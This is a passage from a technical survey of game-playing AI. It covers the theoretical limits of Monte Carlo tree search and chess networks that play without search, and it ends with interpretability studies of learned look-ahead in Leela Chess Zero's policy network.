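The result shows that AlphaGo's selection rule doesn't by itself make it good at long plans. With that rule, the search can still miss a line that looks bad for 20 moves and then wins. But the proof assumes that the search has no useful guidance. If a value network rated the first move of the best line close to 1, the search would go directly down that line. In Go, that guidance has to come from training.

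### Short forced losses

Sampling can also miss a forced loss that is only a few moves away. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied *shallow traps* in chess. A move falls into a trap of level *k* if the opponent can then force a win in *k* moves, counting both players' moves. In grandmaster games, about 12% of positions 47 moves in, counted the same way, contained a trap of level 5 or less.

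A search that tries every move finds such a trap as soon as it looks deep enough. UCT found the level-3 traps but tended to miss deeper ones. In one position with a level-5 trap, it rated the losing move at −0.066 and the best move at −0.063, although the losing move's true value was −1. Ramanujan and colleagues then started UCT from the position after the mistake and let it examine ten times as many positions as the exhaustive search needed, but its estimate stayed above −0.15. UCT spent nearly 70% of its simulations below the depth of the trap, exploring long continuations that a correct reply would have ruled out.

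Ramanujan and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that such traps are unlikely in Go because the winner depends on territory across the whole board. But local fights in Go have forced losses, and AlphaGo Lee's mistake after Lee Sedol's wedge at move 78 suggests that missing one can decide a game.

In a follow-up, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) replaced the random playouts that UCT used to evaluate positions with a chess program's evaluation formula. With 50,000 simulations, UCT was still only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep. They concluded that the nature of chess mattered more than the quality of the evaluation. AlphaZero later mastered chess with an averaging search of the same family, so a much better evaluation and learned priors were together enough to overcome the problem.

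More search can make decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) prove this in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* for artificial games in which every wrong move in a won position loses. Their theorem requires an exploration constant above 8,000 for a search of 1,000 simulations, which is so large that the search would try moves almost evenly. In experiments, they found the same effect in a wider range of artificial games. AlphaGo Fan, however, got stronger with every increase in search that DeepMind tested.

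### What the visit counts compute

These results treat the search as a way of finding the best move. AlphaGo Zero also used it to produce training targets, and Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain what those targets are. They show that the visit shares approximate the probabilities **y** that maximise

Σ *Q*(*a*) · *y*(*a*) − λ · KL(**p**, **y**).

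The sum is the average value of a move drawn from **y**. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(**p**, **y**), measures how far **y** is from the network's priors **p**. The weight λ is *c*√*N* / (*A* + *N*) for *N* simulations and *A* legal moves, so as the search gets longer, λ shrinks and the search follows the priors less and the values more. Mathematicians call this kind of penalty *regularisation*.

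The exact solution is *y*(*a*) = λ · *p*(*a*) / (α − *Q*(*a*)), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the ten simulations worked by hand earlier, the priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the values were 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2. With *c* = 1, λ is 0.243 and the solution is 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03, while the search's visit shares were 0.3, 0.7 and 0. After 1,000 simulations, the formula would give move B about 95%.

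DeepMind designed its selection rule by hand, so this close match to a principled method is reassuring. But the match breaks down with few simulations. Visit counts are whole numbers, so five simulations can produce only a coarse set of probabilities. A good move that the search finds late has too few visits to reflect its value, and a move without visits gets a probability of zero. Grill and colleagues compared a program that used the exact solution with a small version of MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Their program scored much higher with 5 simulations per move, and the two were comparable from about 24 simulations on.

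Very short searches can make the policy worse. Suppose moves A, B and C have priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values −0.2, −0.2 and +0.8. Sampling moves from the priors would give an average value of 0. With two simulations, AlphaZero's rule visits A and then B but not C, so it produces a target policy with an average value of −0.2.

Danihelka and colleagues (2022), in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, fix this by changing which moves the search considers at the root. Their program draws a few different moves at random according to the priors, using Gumbel random numbers, and uses its simulations to compare them. The first move drawn is a fair sample from the network's policy, and the best of the drawn moves is at least as good. So if the search evaluates the moves correctly, its choice is on average at least as good as the network's. In the example, drawing two moves includes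 C 49% of the time, for an average of about +0.29. Their program matched the state of the art in Go and chess and did much better than earlier programs with few simulations.

### Why play can be much better than the network

The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas offers an explanation for why AlphaZero plays much better with search than with its network alone. In *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022), he argues that choosing moves by look-ahead amounts to a step of *Newton's method*, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving for the straight line instead.

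A problem with a single repeated decision shows how this works. Option X pays 1, after which the process continues with probability 0.5. Option Y pays 0.5, and the process continues with probability 0.9. The value *v* of playing perfectly satisfies

*v* = max(1 + 0.5*v*, 0.5 + 0.9*v*).

Always choosing X is worth 2 and always choosing Y is worth 5, so *v* = 5. Suppose a network has learned the poor estimate *v* = 2. Looking one step ahead gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for X and 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 for Y. As an estimate, 2.3 is hardly better than 2, but a player who acts on this comparison chooses Y every time and gets 5, the best possible value.

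In terms of Newton's method, each option is a straight line, and look-ahead picks the line that is highest at the current guess. The value of always playing that option is the point where the line solves the equation. Deeper look-ahead improves the starting guess for this step. If the initial estimate is 0, looking one or two steps ahead leads to X, but looking three steps ahead leads to Y.

This makes a large gap between AlphaZero's network alone and its play with search unsurprising, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap. Newton's method guarantees rapid improvement only when the starting estimate is already fairly close to the truth, which is a reason to train the network well first. The analysis applies directly to a game against an opponent who plays in a fixed way. If the opponent also chooses the best replies, the equation contains minimums as well as maximums, and Newton's method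 can fail to converge.

### Delayed reward and rare reward

Success at Go does not imply success at every problem with a distant goal, because Go's reward comes late but is not rare. In a one-player puzzle with ten choices at each of ten steps and a single winning sequence, random play succeeds once in 10^10 tries. A beginner would almost never see a win, even though the puzzle takes only ten moves, against about 150 for Go.

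AlphaGo Zero would learn nothing useful from such a puzzle. Every game would end in a loss, so the network would learn to rate every position at −1. With all moves rated equal, the search would distribute its visits according to the network's priors, and training on those visits would leave the priors unchanged.

In self-play, by contrast, every game has a winner, even when two beginners play at random. DeepMind also scored games that reached the length limit. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, the most a win-or-loss result can carry, while the result of a random attempt at the puzzle carries about 3.5 billionths of a bit on average. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay informative throughout training.

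AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore evidence that its method works when reward is delayed. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work on problems where success is rare and there is no equally strong opponent, such as finding a long proof.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose a way to measure how much look-ahead a problem really needs. Suppose a program tries every sequence of *k* actions and then runs *m* random playouts from each resulting position. The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of

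*k* + log_*A*(*m*)

that reliably identifies a best next action, where *A* is the number of actions available at each step. The program needs about *A*^*H* playouts per decision for an effective horizon of *H*.

In the puzzle, a program that looks one step ahead needs about 10^9 playouts per choice to find a single win, so the effective horizon is 1 + 9 = 10, the full length of the puzzle. Now suppose, for illustration, that the best move in a Go position won 52% of random playouts and every other move won 50%. About 10,000 playouts per move would usually be enough to detect the difference. With 250 legal moves, the effective horizon would be 1 + log₂₅₀(10,000), or about 2.7, compared with a game length of 150 moves.

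In real Go, the move that does best in random playouts is often not the best move. Each round of policy iteration replaces the playout policy with a better one, so the same short look-ahead finds better moves.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed the effective horizon for 155 problems from standard benchmarks. It was better than earlier measures at predicting when two common learning algorithms would succeed. The algorithms tended to succeed on problems where the action that looked best under random play was also the best action. The problems had one player and no randomness, and Go wasn't among them, so its effective horizon remains unknown. Still, the measure shows why a game's length is a poor guide to how much planning it requires.

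### Which assumptions fail with neural networks

Exact policy iteration needs the correct value of every position, but a network learns from the positions that self-play reaches and estimates the rest. Go has no draws under AlphaGo's rules, so the optimal value of every position is either +1 or −1. If every estimate were off by less than 1, all winning moves would have values above zero and all losing moves would have values below zero, so the network would play perfectly without search. But a network that gives the empty board a value of 0 is already off by 1, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

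Shah and colleagues prove that tree search combined with learning converges when the learner is *nearest neighbours*, which estimates a position's value from the most similar positions it has seen. The number of samples it needs grows as (1/ε)^(*d*+4), where ε is the allowed error and *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. If each of Go's 361 intersections counted as one dimension, halving the error would take about 10^110 times as many samples. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games, so its network must have exploited regularities in Go that the theorem doesn't assume.

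Training could also have gone in circles, with each version beating the last but forgetting how to beat earlier ones. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier researchers had warned about. They observed this in their training runs, but no theorem guarantees it. Plaat writes that a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning is still future work.

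### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

Self-play is especially well justified in two-player zero-sum games. A perfect strategy in such a game guarantees at least the game's optimal value against any opponent, so a program can learn it without knowing whom it will face. Hidden information, as in poker, complicates this even when the game is two-player and zero-sum.

The guarantee disappears when the players' interests partly coincide. For example, if two drivers approaching each other must each choose a side of the road, one program might learn in self-play to keep left and another to keep right. Each does perfectly with copies of itself, but the two crash when they meet. With three players, two can cooperate against the third, so there may be no strategy that guarantees a player a fair share.

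Looking further ahead can also hurt when players' interests differ. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2012) analyses economic games in which every player looks a fixed number of moves ahead. In auctions for search advertising, looking two moves ahead keeps the total benefit within a constant factor of the best possible, while looking only one move ahead can lead to arbitrarily poor results. In one class of resource-sharing games, the order reverses, and players who look further ahead can end up with arbitrarily bad outcomes. The analysis includes no learning, but it shows that better planning by each player need not produce a better result for all of them.

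## Chess networks that play without search

In theory, a network with accurate enough values needs no search. Researchers have mostly used chess to test how close real networks can come to this. Anyone can download strong chess networks, such as those of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and play them against humans and engines of every strength. The best engines search, so they can produce training data for a network that doesn't. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the Computer Chess Rating Lists rated Stockfish 3,652 and Leela 3,444 on 19 April 2026, both with search.

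A network can play without search in two ways. A *policy player* evaluates the position once and plays the move with the highest probability, as AlphaGo Zero's raw network did. A *value player* rates every legal move separately and plays the best one. This takes 20 to 30 evaluations per move and in effect looks one move ahead, without searching the opponent's replies.

### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

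In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn the results of Stockfish's search. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

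The largest network had 270 million weights. It was a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, in which every part of the input can influence every other part within one layer. Given a position and a possible move, it output a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chances, from 0% to 100%. The program used these probabilities to calculate an average winning chance for each legal move and played the move with the highest average, so it was a value player.

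Chess games soon reach positions that no earlier game contained, so the network could not rely on memorized answers. Only 1.3% of the starting positions in the puzzle test had appeared in its training data. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. The network solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, and AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move solved 95.6%.

The network learned more from Stockfish's scores for every move than from its best move alone. In tests of networks with 9 million weights, one trained on the scores solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Ruoss and colleagues think this is largely because each position supplies about 30 scores but only one best move.

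### One network, several ratings

In blitz games (a few minutes per player) on Lichess, the large network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between engines and set its rating scale using the 2,299 figure. If the two ratings were comparable, a player rated 2,895 would score 97% against one rated 2,299.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several causes. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the same rating may mean different strengths in the two groups. The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely. People also tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and the network sometimes failed to win those games.

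The network had trouble finishing games because it chose each move afresh. In one game, a smaller version passed over a forced checkmate in three moves for one in five, because both counted as a 100% chance of winning. Nothing ensured that it would follow the same route on its next move. To fix this, the program let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning. The network was already winning those games, but its playing-strength ratings include a little help from search.

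Blitz also favors a network without search, because extra time improves people's play but not the network's. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls, so they avoid the word "grandmaster". The only result they found outside online blitz is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Five straight wins are consistent with any win rate above 48%.

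*CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess network that takes text prompts, rated Ruoss and colleagues' three networks again, this time against Stockfish.

| Weights | Engine tournament | Lichess, against programs | Lichess, against humans | Against Stockfish (*CHSM8*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 million | 2,025 | 2,054 | | 2,403 |
| 136 million | 2,259 | 2,156 | | 2,584 |
| 270 million | 2,299 | 2,299 | 2,895 | 2,505 |

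The new ratings are 200 to 380 points above the tournament ratings, and the two larger networks swap ranks. A single rating for a searchless network therefore means little unless the opponents are known. The tournament scale is still useful because later studies set their own scales by assigning the 270-million-weight network its tournament rating of 2,299.

### Networks trained on tree search

In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network was as strong as their DeepMind network. The Leela network was rated 2,292 as a policy player and 2,418 as a value player. Leela Chess Zero's 2024 reply, *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*, reported that the project's newest transformer solved more hard puzzles as a policy player than DeepMind's network did as a value player.

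Leela's networks, like AlphaZero's, learn to predict how a tree search divided its visits among the moves and who won. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a Leela network with 243 million weights on 500 million games. The games came from an earlier Leela network playing itself and searching 600 positions per move. At about 200 positions per game, that is about 60 trillion searched positions, compared with about 7 trillion simulations in AlphaGo Zero's longer run. The new network was rated 2,347 as a policy player, using about a thirtieth of the computation per move of DeepMind's network. As a value player, it was rated 2,385.

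Much of the efficiency came from adapting the transformer to the chessboard. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer read the board as a line of symbols and had to learn from its training data how the squares relate to each other. Opposite corners are far apart in that line, though a bishop can move between them. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) added a component that calculates from the whole position how strongly to link each square to every other. Its 191-million-weight network reached 2,374 as a policy player and 2,466 as a value player.

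The newer program's rating of 2,466 is almost the same as the 2,470 that AlphaZero's 27.6-million-weight network reached with 400 simulations per move. The ratings come from different tournaments but use the same scale, with margins of error of 36 and 16 points respectively. Based on Monroe and Chalmers' figure for AlphaZero's network, the newer program also needed only about a fifth of the computation per move. This is good evidence for the intuition explanation, since better judgement replaced nearly all of AlphaZero's search.

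In a few positions, a network's evaluation without search was more accurate than a very deep search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, from a lost position, built a *fortress*, a defence that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the game as clearly won for itself. The game was drawn, and Monroe and Chalmers' network had given a draw a 76% chance and the only drawing move a probability of 93%. The network also found each of White's moves in a well-known game where Nigel Short marched his king up the board to help attack Jan Timman's king. It had trained only on self-play, so it hadn't learned those moves from a record of the game. But its developers picked these examples, and they don't report how often it misses such plans.

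### What search still adds

The same networks play much better with search. The table uses the policy player as the starting point. Its first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament and the third from *CHSM8*.

| Network | Without search | With search | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | 693 |
| Older Leela network (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | 566 |
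| ChessLFM (chess) | 1,687 | 2,001 (search to depth 3) | 314 |
| KataGo (Go) | 2,738 | 4,500 (512 simulations) | 1,762 |

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the KataGo figures in an appendix, on the scale of the GoRatings world ranking. The calculation starts from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and assumes that it would win at least 90% of its games against the world's best player. The other ratings are then derived from games between programs. In one step, KataGo's raw network won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network that ran 1,600 simulations per move, a gap of more than 800 points. Another step extrapolates the effect of search from 1,600 simulations to 80,000.

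The result, 2,738, is the level of a weak professional. It is about 300 points below DeepMind's rating for AlphaGo Zero's raw network, although KataGo's network is probably the better one, so at least one of the estimates must be far off. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) still relied on the 2,738. KataGo bots without search ranked among strong European players on the KGS server, which is consistent with that estimate. The Elo formula gives KataGo's raw network about one win in 590 games against the world's top player, who was then rated 3,845. With 128 simulations or more, KataGo was superhuman.

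Search seems to add less in chess than in Go. This may be partly because strong chess players often draw, which keeps their ratings closer together. The KataGo gain also comes from games between KataGo's own networks, so self-play bias may inflate it.

With a good network, even a small search can produce strong play. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, trained a network on 5 million of Ruoss and colleagues' positions and added a search five half-moves deep. Their program reached a rating above 2,500 in games against strength-limited versions of Stockfish, although it examined at most 364 positions per move when it followed the three best-rated moves at each step. Searching deeper raised the rating most, while following five moves instead of three added little.

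### Self-play with no search at all

Networks like Leela's learn to predict what a search would do, which doesn't quite prepare them to play without one. The search's visit counts are only an approximate guide to which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a weaker player without search will reach different ones. Miłosz and colleagues therefore continued training Leela's released Chessformer network through self-play without search.

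At each position, the network sampled a move from its policy, played it, and evaluated the new position. Training made the move more likely if the player's prospects had improved and less likely if they had worsened. Suppose the network rates a position +0.1 for the player to move, on a scale from −1 to +1. If it rates the next position −0.3 for the opponent, which is +0.3 for the player, the move gets a credit of 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage instead subtracted the value before the move from the final result of the game. Using the next position's value lets training assess each move separately, but the assessment is only as accurate as the network's values.

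Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. Without such a penalty, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four half-moves of the game. The original network had spread 95% of its probability over about 22,000 sequences.

The main run used 2,000 training steps and about 2 million positions. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength barely changed, as the network from this run gained 12 Elo points, plus or minus 8. The highest-rated version gained 17 and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many versions exaggerates its gain, and note that they trained each version only once.

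The gains in puzzles came almost entirely from positions where the original network had nearly chosen the right move. In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice, and further training corrected 29% of these. It corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%. The training thus reordered moves that the network had already learned from the earlier search to consider. This may be partly because the penalty kept the network close to its starting point. A longer run with more exploration might find new moves.

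### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Miłosz and colleagues also trained the original network for 2,000 steps directly on puzzle solutions, leaving out the test puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, a gain about three times as large as the best from self-play. On puzzles rated 2,400 or higher, accuracy rose from 60% to 68%. But the network's playing strength fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

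Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection instead of the network's own games. Puzzles also always have a winning solution, unlike most positions in a game, so a network trained only on puzzles may get worse at the quiet moves that make up most of a game.

The self-play versions show the same mismatch between puzzle scores and playing strength on a smaller scale. The version with the best puzzle score after self-play, 94.9%, was rated 6 points below the original, a difference within the margin of error. Another version solved 83% of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, their network and the older Leela policy player had nearly equal ratings, although they solved 95.4% and 88.6% of the puzzles. Puzzle scores, which measure success at finding forced wins, are therefore poor evidence of a network's overall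 strength or its judgement in other positions.

### Whether intuition is enough

These networks show that strong play doesn't require search at the moment of choosing a move, but not that strong judgement can develop without it. Stockfish's search produced the labels for DeepMind's network, and tree search produced the targets for Leela's. Monroe and colleagues report that networks trained on games from different kinds of Leela network reached almost the same strength, and infer that the strength of the searching program matters far more than the kind of network inside it. Searchless self-play doesn't show that judgement can develop without search either, because it began from a network trained on search and added little to its strength.

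A network trained to reproduce a search's results also plays less well than the search itself. In the tournament, the 270-million-weight network was 412 Elo points behind the Stockfish setting that had labelled its training data, so its expected score against that setting was about 9%. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

A network's size can limit how much it learns. Braun trained a network with 470,000 weights on the stored search results of his chess program, whose own network had 6.3 million. Even with 100,000 searches per move, the small network was rated 2,873, below the 2,925 that the large one reached with 1,000.

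Forced mates show the limits of what a network can judge in a single evaluation. To solve a mate in five, a player must find the first move and then solve a mate in four. Dividing the success rate for mates in five by the rate for mates in four therefore gives a rough accuracy for the first move, if the remaining problem is about as hard as the mates in four in the test. The rates below are for the original network in Miłosz and colleagues' study.

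| Forced mate in | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The first move gets harder to find as the mate gets longer, so the failures are not only due to having more moves to get wrong. Yet the network found the first move of a mate in five about three times in four without search. It may recognise typical mating patterns, or it may calculate some of the replies within its single evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues looked for signs of such calculation by varying the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4 and 81% with 16, and didn't improve further with 32. A network that calculates step by step would need many layers, but so might one that recognises complex patterns.

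## What interpretability finds inside game-playing networks

A chess network might find a forced mate by recognising a pattern or by working out some of the replies internally. Its results in play don't show which, so researchers have studied the calculations inside game-playing networks. This research is called *interpretability*.

### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a network computes a large set of numbers, its *activations*, from those of the layer before. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact about the position from one layer's activations. To find out whether a chess network represents threats to the queen, for example, they record a layer's activations in thousands of positions with and without such a threat, then fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains information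 about these threats.

The probe has to be simple because the board already determines every fact about the position, including the best move, so a large enough probe could compute the answer without using anything the network learned. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network, it is detecting something the network learned in training.

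A probe only shows that the information is present in the network's activations. The network may produce it as a by-product and never use it, or the probe may be detecting something else that usually occurs alongside it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the move changes. *Ablation* sets some activations to zero, *activation patching* replaces them with the values from a slightly different position, and *steering* shifts them in a chosen direction.

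Interventions can also mislead. The altered activations may be unlike any that occur naturally, so the network may play differently only because the change broke something. A good experiment also includes comparable changes elsewhere in the network and shows that they affect play less.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to trace when AlphaZero's network learned concepts that human players use. They trained a network with 20 residual blocks for a million steps and saved copies along the way. The concepts they tested for included the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation formula, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 others that they defined themselves. They took the test positions from human games, although the network had trained only on games against itself.

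Each block has 16,384 activations. A probe was a weighted sum of these, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. For concepts with a numerical score, McGrath and colleagues measured accuracy as

*r*² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect probe therefore scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

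Starting at about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training, many concepts became easier to read, and the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. The *r*² for Stockfish's overall score exceeded 0.75 in the middle blocks from step 64,000. A second training run gave very similar results. The network's own value estimate depended mainly on material early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only much later.

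These results suggest that self-play led the network to many of the concepts that human players had found useful, which fits the idea of stored judgement. They also hint at look-ahead. The probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and they became more accurate from block to block. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead.

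The probe's largest errors also suggest that the network looks ahead. In all 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's formula, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured, because Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

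However, a network could also recognise a mate threat directly from the arrangement of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the activations they probed, and they note that probes measure correlation, not causation.

### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, added interventions in their study of a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Information passes between squares through *attention heads*, each of which calculates how strongly every square draws on every other. The network scores a move using only the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also store future moves at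 the squares where those moves start and land.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They come from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, filtered to keep those in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while the large network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

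For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the solution but barely affected the tiny network's output. They then ran the large network on the original puzzle while replacing the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the spoiled version. They measured how much this lowered the *log odds* of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the large network gave that move.

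Replacing the layer 10 activations at the landing square of the player's second move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 uninvolved squares averaged 0.55. In the example, the activations at h4 therefore influence whether the network plays the knight move, even though the rook will reach h4 only after Black's reply.

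Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that passes information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. When they set the one number that controls this link to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. The network calculates about 1.5 million such numbers for each position, and removing the same head's other 4,095 had a much smaller effect.

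Other heads may work out what the second move would achieve. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 mostly link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the player's second move is a rook move, the rook heads could calculate what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from that square in the heads for the piece that moves there. They used puzzles whose solution continues beyond the second move, and in 60% of them the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

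Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the second move would land. Given the landing square *a* of the first move, it scored every square *y* by

score(*y*) = (*U* **h**_*y*) · (*V* **h**_*a*),

where **h**_*y* is the list of 768 activations at square *y*, and *U* and *V* are tables of weights that shorten each list to 32 numbers. The square with the highest score was correct in 92% of the test puzzles, compared with 15% when the probe used a network with random weights.

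Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Pattern recognition alone doesn't easily explain why the network depends so much on what a rook could do from h4, though it could explain why the square stands out as important.

But the evidence comes from a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only hard puzzles that the network solved and in which the opponent's replies were nearly forced. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%. The study doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in quiet positions, which make up most of a game.

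### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested how far ahead the same network looks. The network's use of future moves depended heavily on which moves shared a landing square. The table shows the effect of replacing the activations at the square where the player's next move will land.

| Landing squares of three consecutive moves (player, opponent, player) | Effect on the network's choice |
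| --- | --- |
| The opponent lands where the player just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| The player's next move lands where the opponent just moved | Weak |

This order held for the player's second and third moves and, less clearly, for the fourth. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also linked some of the later moves to the first one. Cruz concludes that the network handles moves at different distances with similar mechanisms.

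The fourth move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In 2,200 puzzles with four moves by the player and three replies, the probe predicted the fourth move only slightly better than it did on a network with random weights. Replacing the activations at that move's landing square had a small effect. These lines are as long as a mate in four, yet the newer Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues studied found the first move of a mate in five about three times in four. Unless that network looks much further ahead, it must find some of these moves by recognising patterns or by calculating only part of the line.

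Cruz's results also show why both tools are needed. A probe could read the opponent's replies accurately, but replacing the activations where those replies landed had no significant effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. The information was present, but Cruz could not show that the network used it directly.

A search also compares different lines of play. Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles and found 609 in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was fairly sure how each line would continue. Replacing the activations for the second move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. This evidence is weaker than the results on single lines because the four groups that Cruz analysed contained between 36 and 111 puzzles each.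 Cruz also accepts that sophisticated pattern matching might explain the findings.

### Solutions that the final layers discard

A network can calculate the right move and still play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. To see which move the network would play if it stopped early, they used a *logit lens*, which switches off the later layers and sends the activations straight to the part of the network that chooses the move. They then had these shortened networks play each other.

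| Layers used | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elo | 351 | 832 | 1,028 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

The last three layers added 1,151 rating points, more than the first twelve combined. But the part that chooses the move learned to use the last layer's output, so the middle layers may contain more knowledge than these ratings reflect.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move is the top choice in some earlier layer but not in the final output. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In every forgotten puzzle, the network gave the player's later moves more than 50% probability after the correct first move. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither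 captured a piece nor gave check.

The network still seemed to be looking ahead in these positions. A probe correctly predicted the landing square of the player's second move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Removing the single attention link that Jenner and colleagues had found often lowered the correct move's probability, in one case from 5.8% to 1.0%.

To find out what overrode the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change features such as king safety, as scored by Stockfish 8's formula. For a feature *c*, a layer's preference is

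Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*),

where π(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to move *m* and Δ*c*(*m*) is how much that move changes the feature. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, and the last layers shifted towards safer ones.

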